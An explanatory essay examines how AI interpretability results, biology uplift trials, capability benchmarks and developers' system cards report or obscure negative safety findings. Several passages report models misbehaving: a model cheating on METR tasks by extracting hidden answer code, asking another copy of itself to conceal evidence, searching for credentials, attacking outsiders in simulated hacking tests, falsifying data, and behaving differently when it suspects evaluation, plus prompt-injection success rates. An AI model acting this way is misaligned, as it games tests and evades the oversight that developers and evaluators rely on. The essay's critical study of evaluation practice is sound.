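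Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wide range of data sets. Two of the DeepMind researchers worked on both projects, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, members of the team describe how promising results repeatedly misled them. They had hoped the autoencoders would do better, but each time they tried hard to find a strong baseline, the improvement disappeared. Their results were "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post. Kantamneni and colleagues tested their own results against strong baselines, which McGreivy and Hakim had to do for other people's papers on fluid equations.

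In the preprint, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that there were "surprisingly few negative results" about sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. This could be because of publication bias, or because few people were running such tests.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later addressed the question that Marks thought the DeepMind test had missed. The researchers made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check whether autoencoders found those features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data from the wrong features, just as 4 and 8 add up to the same total as 5 and 7.

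Real models may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial data. The preprint's abstract also gave the 9% figure for sparse autoencoders in general, whereas the conference version limits the finding to three of four designs. Someone who read only the preprint would not know that the finding did not hold for every design.

### A method that explains a quarter of the prompts

Anthropic published its own interpretability method in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, its researchers replace parts of a language model with a more readable component trained to imitate those parts. They then graph the steps the substitute takes to reach its answer to a given prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the graph might show a step representing Texas on the way to "Austin".

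Before presenting their examples, Anthropic's researchers wrote that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that the examples were successes. Readers therefore know that they are looking at a selection.

Readers can also use the figure to work out how much a graph with no sign of danger should lower their estimate of the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model follows a dangerous line of reasoning in a given type of task, and that a graph always reveals this reasoning if the researchers can make sense of the graph. If they have a one-in-four chance of making sense of it, one graph with no sign of danger lowers the risk only to 0.075 / 0.975, or 7.7%. A reader who had seen only the successful examples might have thought the risk was close to zero.

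Even 7.7% may be too high. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the rate could be lower on prompts other people care about. The graph also describes the substitute model, which only approximates the original.

The graphs leave out part of the mechanism as well. Language models use a process called attention to select which earlier words to draw on at each point. The graphs show what information passes from an earlier word to a later one, but not why the model selected the earlier word. They are also hard to read when a feature's role is to prevent an answer.

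*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a later paper by other researchers, presents a method for searching for the signals that cause a model to attend to one word rather than another, without needing a substitute model.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* also reports this limitation, stating that its tool for interpreting such graphs automatically does not yet model attention explicitly. The evidence for the tool comes from short factual prompts on one small model, and the paper does not claim that the tool would work on long reasoning or larger models without changes. People who use the tool can learn of these limits without going back to Anthropic's papers.

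### Novices in a biology laboratory

An AI model that outperforms experts on written biology questions might or might not help someone with little laboratory experience make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial on this question. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, and the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

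Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them.

This null result is weak because only nine people succeeded, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times the rate without AI.

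Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had also overestimated the success rates. Because so few people succeeded, the researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose somebody had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or made no difference. A trial that detects a doubling 36% of the time, and reports one by mistake 5% of the time, has found nothing. The chance that AI doubles the odds is now

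0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

So the null result should move this person only from 50% to 40%.

The researchers found hints of a benefit elsewhere. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

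Hong and colleagues say they had not planned this analysis in advance. They also disclose that they relaxed the criterion for success at producing virus after the trial ended but before they learned who had been in which group. In the abstract, they conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but were associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is somewhat strong for the main outcome, because the interval includes a more than twofold increase.

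The trial also dates from June to August 2025. GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks, and another new model in its final days. Hong and colleagues warn that newer models and tools may help more, that novices may get better at using them, and that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

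Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real amateur. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and used models without the safety filters that can block dangerous requests. Completing the tasks would not show that someone could carry out the whole project alone.

Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. A developer that cited the 5.2% and 6.6% as evidence that a new model is safe would repeat the mistake of applying the detector's 95% to long tasks.

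### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle, based on the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that it could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

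| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the model could not do the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Neither assumption is likely to be right every time. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR for assessing a capable model. Without that data, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

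METR published all three figures and said that none of them was a robust measurement. In March, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* had already lowered METR's earlier figures for recent models by up to 20%. In June, the choice of how to count cheating changed the result more than twentyfold. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed its usual method and stated nothing false, but readers would not have known how much the result depended on that choice.

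METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

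OpenAI had also told METR about the model's misbehaviour inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

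By this reasoning, even a drop in reported incidents would not clearly be good news, because it could mean either that the models have improved or that the monitoring has stopped working. METR accepts that tests before release cannot settle which is true, and says that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

At least some news coverage kept the caveat. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the problem in its headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the figures barely usable, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained how the scoring changed them. By contrast, journalists comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores had left out the test conditions. METR may have made the caveat harder to omit by giving three incompatible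 figures, because anyone quoting one had to choose among them. Even so, Transformer compared the 11.3-hour figure with the horizons of two Claude models, though its interval of 5 to 40 hours can hardly support such a ranking.

### Capability presented as safety

Good results can also mislead if nobody mentions that the test measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued that many safety benchmarks mostly reward models for being more capable. A company could then train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

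To test how many benchmarks were open to such use, they gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

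| What a model has to do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognise moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoid common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Give answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resist jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Avoid stereotypes in ambiguous questions (BBQ Ambiguous) | −37% |
| Avoid telling users what they want to hear (Sycophancy) | −67% |
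| Lack knowledge related to biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The negative figures in the table show that more capable models can also do worse on safety.

Some calibration scores improve with accuracy because of how they are calculated. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. One popular measure, the Brier score, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the calibration error. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its penalty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. An equally well-calibrated model that is right 90% of the time has a penalty of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears to be better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation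 with accuracy across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

A benchmark can correlate highly with general capability and still measure safety. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, they are more truthful in that respect, and their users benefit. The criticism is that developers can take credit for safety work when the improvement would have come anyway.

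Stating a benchmark's limits did not always stop developers from presenting scores that correlate with capability as measures of safety. BBQ, a test for social bias, includes questions whose answers are clear from the text, as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on these questions had a 77% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, prominent developers such as Google DeepMind still reported them as a measure of safety.

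Two later studies used other models and benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable results. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was strongly negative, so a company could hardly use those scores to present capability as safety.

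BBQ's accuracy score supports the charge better. It was more closely related to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score is the same either way. Desai and colleagues report that this is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new model.

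Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency simply followed capability. Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, so the patterns do not seem limited to one generation of models. But they did not separate out the general ability that affects nearly all scores. They also point out that benchmarks with the same label may disagree because safety has several aspects, not because the tests are bad.

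Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models, measuring capability by scores on two knowledge tests. Higher-scoring models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and about the same at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When the researchers tested about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is well established.

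In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would get a main score of 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models they scored. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives a model credit for safety if it tries to do something harmful and fails. Llama-3.1-8B got the highest score on it but had the second-lowest knowledge score of the 18 models compared. Part of its apparent safety may therefore come from incompetence and would disappear in a more capable version.

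Wang and colleagues also reported that one of their findings disappeared when they tested more models. With seven models, good results on AgentHarm seemed to go with poor recognition of safe records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A team that had stopped at seven models could have published a trade-off between two kinds of safety that was probably due to chance.

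*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, likewise concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It cites work in which training aimed at safety reduced agents' weaknesses much more than would be expected from greater capability alone.

The charge therefore holds for some benchmarks, particularly those that mostly test knowledge or accuracy, but not for safety benchmarks as a whole. None of these studies measures how often developers have misused the scores or shows that they meant to mislead anyone. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which is modelled on *Safetywashing*, applies the same kind of audit to the opposite error. It examines how academic papers misreport what AI can do, including by failing to state clearly which version of a model they tested.

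Ren and colleagues want the creators of safety benchmarks to report how closely scores correlate with model capability. To show that a safety technique works, developers can also test the same model with and without it, which rules out a more capable model as the cause of any gain. Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice would last, because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers face pressure to raise their scores by any means available.

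## What AI developers disclose in their own safety reports

AI developers usually publish their safety scores in a system card, a report released with a new model that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A system card resembles a long research paper, but its authors work for the company that sells the model. The company alone decides what to include and when to publish, and no outsider can reject the card for a missing baseline or an undisclosed limitation.

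Readers also have trouble repeating the tests. Some of the main results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Others come from unpublished laboratory data. For its most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI used a version of the model without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

Developers have a reason to overstate their models' useful abilities and understate the dangerous ones. Reviewers might reject a paper about a biology program that keeps failing, but a developer that reports the same failures in a system card can use them to argue that its model could not help anyone make a weapon and therefore needs fewer safeguards.

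Developers can also correct a system card after publishing it. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admits that it wrongly reported training the model on only the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark, when it had also used the public test puzzles. The scores came from a separate set. OpenAI has revised Astra's card several times since 3 September. It corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Six days after the release, it also expanded its warning that a model with no failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, may still be unreliable elsewhere.

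### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports several unfavourable results. Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly when the requests concerned illegal substances. It also did worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested models as agents without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

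Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit of a model's behaviour. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026), the audit covered about 2,000 scenarios, and Opus 5.5 tried to exceed the limits set for it about 85% less often than two recent models. All the attempts were minor, and the model reported them itself. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts there were. A fall from 100 to 15 would be strong evidence of improvement, while a fall from seven to one could be luck.

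In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company says that it extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but that the tests still have limits. It lists four limitations of its case about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which it published in August:

- Models may have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes.
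- Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- They may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected.

Two outside organisations, Frontier Design and METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It tested the model's capabilities on five tasks and had access to it for ten business days. METR states that it did not try to verify whether the model crosses any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its conclusion about AI research, a weaker claim than saying an outsider confirmed it. METR's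 work provides no support for the 85% figure.

Anthropic bases its main conclusions on its own judgement. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, partly because the model still has several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. It also says that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers, and that internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

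Anthropic calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", a rating that no test can produce. In July, it called the risk "very low" for Opus 5, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*. In the September card, Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains" low and refers to its August report. Someone who had last read the July card could easily miss that the rating had worsened.

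### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the company's safety findings in seven points, which also appear at the start of the system card. OpenAI discloses that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its risk policy, and that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the other points report improvements.

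OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. As evidence, its system card reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of OpenAI employees' coding tasks (34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks). If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But an automated monitor assigned the flags, and a language model simulated the responses from software tools. OpenAI considers the result more useful as a signal about risk inside the company than as a direct measure of safety for customers. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords.

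Models may behave better when they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is a sensible check, but it cannot remove tasks in which a model noticed the test without mentioning it. The system card's discussion of this point ends with a sentence about the limitations that evaluation awareness introduces, which the separate overview leaves out.

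Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes a test in which it gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a vulnerable service nearby that they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test involved only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that the warning was needed. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in two of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated,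 and AISI says the evidence would be notably weaker if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded this.

OpenAI's account of this test gives no figure for Sol. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) later reported that, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, AISI found such attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs and 6.3% of Sol's. These rates differ from those in the card, presumably because the set-up was different. But Astra, the newer model, did worse than Sol on this test, which a reader of the overview would not expect.

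Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much it was set to reason.

Suppose that a model never falsifies data when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the observed falsification rate of 0.17% implies a rate of 0.34% in the remaining runs. If it recognises 99% of them, usually without mentioning it, the rate in the remaining runs is 17%. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

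Another outside test supports OpenAI's claims more clearly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, studied prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. In OpenAI's own test of similar attacks, the defence succeeded 99.79% of the time, but that figure counts each attempt separately. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time.

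### Independent measures of disclosure

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose more than readers could demand of them, though readers can demand little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about subjects such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from the addition of new indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14.

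These scores predate both September cards. They measure openness about details rather than candour about limitations, as do the answers to the reproducibility checklist for language papers.

*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. The researchers, who consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, want developers to explain what their tests measure, how they ran them and how the results affected their decisions, so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests were.

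OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether Astra could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and compares the model's scores with thresholds based on expert performance. Because Astra has learned to refuse some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculates what the model would have scored if every refusal counted as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as right |
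|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two thresholds on its unadjusted scores and three on its adjusted scores. OpenAI uses the adjusted scores, which are higher, and treats the model as dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could have truthfully reported only the unadjusted scores. OpenAI adds that two of the tests may no longer distinguish between strong models.

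The next level of danger is harder to assess. OpenAI reserves it for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people. Astra stayed below the thresholds on all four tests for this level. Its best scores on two new tests were 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI says these thresholds were difficult to set and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In describing the two tests, it does not say whether it set the thresholds before it saw Astra's scores. A small change to the thresholds would not affect the verdict, but readers cannot independently check whether the danger begins at 0.60.

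### Weaknesses that developers withhold

Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave out details. If a company explained exactly how to get round its safeguards, attackers could use the method before the company fixed the problem. Details of how it trained a model could help its competitors. Publishing test questions can ruin a test, because later models may learn the answers from the internet. OpenAI has never published the 60 questions in one of its biology tests, so it can be fairly sure that they were not in Astra's training data.

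These are better reasons for hiding a method than for hiding that a weakness exists. A company could report that testers got round its safeguards in three of 50 attempts, and how much harm the answers could have done, without describing the technique. It can also mark where it has removed something. Anthropic's Risk Report includes a section on the scope of its redactions. Under the earlier disclosure models, a marked redaction is better than silence because readers know that the developer has the information.

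Outside evaluators can also examine material that is too sensitive for the public. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, using an unredacted copy that Anthropic provided. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February and a revised one that it received on 3 March, before Anthropic had updated the public version. It said that it would publish another review if the final text contained changes that affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a developer could get a favourable review of one document and then publish another.

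Readers then have to rely on the evaluator, whose access depends on the developer. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary for Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. METR disclosed both arrangements, and its agreement for Opus 5.5 was unpaid. Readers still cannot see what an early draft contained, but they could if evaluators published a list of the changes developers requested, with any secret details removed.

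### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for adjusting the pace of AI development so that safety measures stay ahead of what models can do. His proposals included embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

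Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later. It describes the model as its first release since the call to pace development, and mentions the outside testing in the next sentence. However, METR's tests did not result from the pledge. Ten business days before the 22 September release was 8 September, so METR must have had access before Amodei's article appeared. METR also ran its capability tests remotely, through an API (the interface that lets outside software use a model), rather than inside the company.

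By early October, neither company seems to have announced that an embedded evaluator had started work. Less than four weeks had passed since the pledges, so it is too early to call this a broken promise.

An evaluator who has ten days to test a finished model before release can look for new failures, but cannot find out which failures the developer already knows about. An evaluator embedded in the company could find out by comparing the card with the test logs. If the team with the deception detector had left out the detector's 60% result on long tasks, an embedded evaluator could have discovered the omission in an afternoon.

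This would work only if the evaluator could see abandoned tests as well as those the company planned to publish, and could object in public without the company's permission. A company that could choose the evaluator, edit the report and end the arrangement at any time would keep most of the control it has now. Evaluators who work beside the same colleagues for months may also become reluctant to embarrass them, a risk that a visiting team hardly faces.

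### What a candid card is evidence of

An admission is good evidence of honesty if it hurts the developer and outsiders could not easily have discovered the fact. Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models meets the first condition fairly well. So does OpenAI's publishing of Apollo's view that its own favourable results prove little. A general warning that tests have limits hardly hurts a developer, since it applies to every model.

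A developer can write a very honest model card for a dangerous model. The card can also be short because the developer did not look hard for problems. Suppose two models each have ten serious weaknesses. One developer finds eight and reports seven, while the other finds three and reports them all. The second developer has been more candid, but its customers know about fewer than half as many of the weaknesses. A reader who counted admissions would wrongly trust the second model more.

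Mowshowitz, who reviews many system cards, gives Anthropic some credit for its openness but thinks its evidence of safety has become weak. In his thezvi post *Claude Opus 4.6*, he wrote that formal tests were "no longer good enough to tell us that much". He objected that Anthropic had relied on a survey of its employees when its tests could not rule out that the model had reached a higher level of danger in AI research. He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, and that every other company's system was worse. After Opus 5 came out, he complained that the tests of autonomy were still saturated, with scores too high to be informative, and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

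Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's argument that Opus 5 was less dangerous in biology partly because it wasted time checking its own work and misjudged the size of tasks. He replied that a sensible user would notice such problems and correct them with better instructions. His objection is convincing for bad habits, which a user can often fix, but less so when both the model and its user lack expert judgement. Anthropic reasons similarly about Opus 5.5, citing weaknesses that limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic could answer the objection by reporting how the model performed when a competent person was allowed to intervene.

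The developers do not claim that their tests prove safety. OpenAI writes that its alignment results provide "some evidence" that good behaviour carries over to new situations, and that readers should weigh them alongside the remaining failures. It still cites those results as a reason to be confident in releasing Astra. These positions are compatible, because a company may have to decide while it is still uncertain. But OpenAI is judging evidence about its own product, and it would lose money by delaying the release.

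A developer can also report its results accurately but change the standard for judging them. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic revised its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help people who wanted to cause harm. The new one covers only models that can stand in for scarce human experts, so it is harder to reach. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, though Mowshowitz did not find its explanation convincing. If the card had also given the verdict under the old threshold, readers could have seen whether the new wording changed it.
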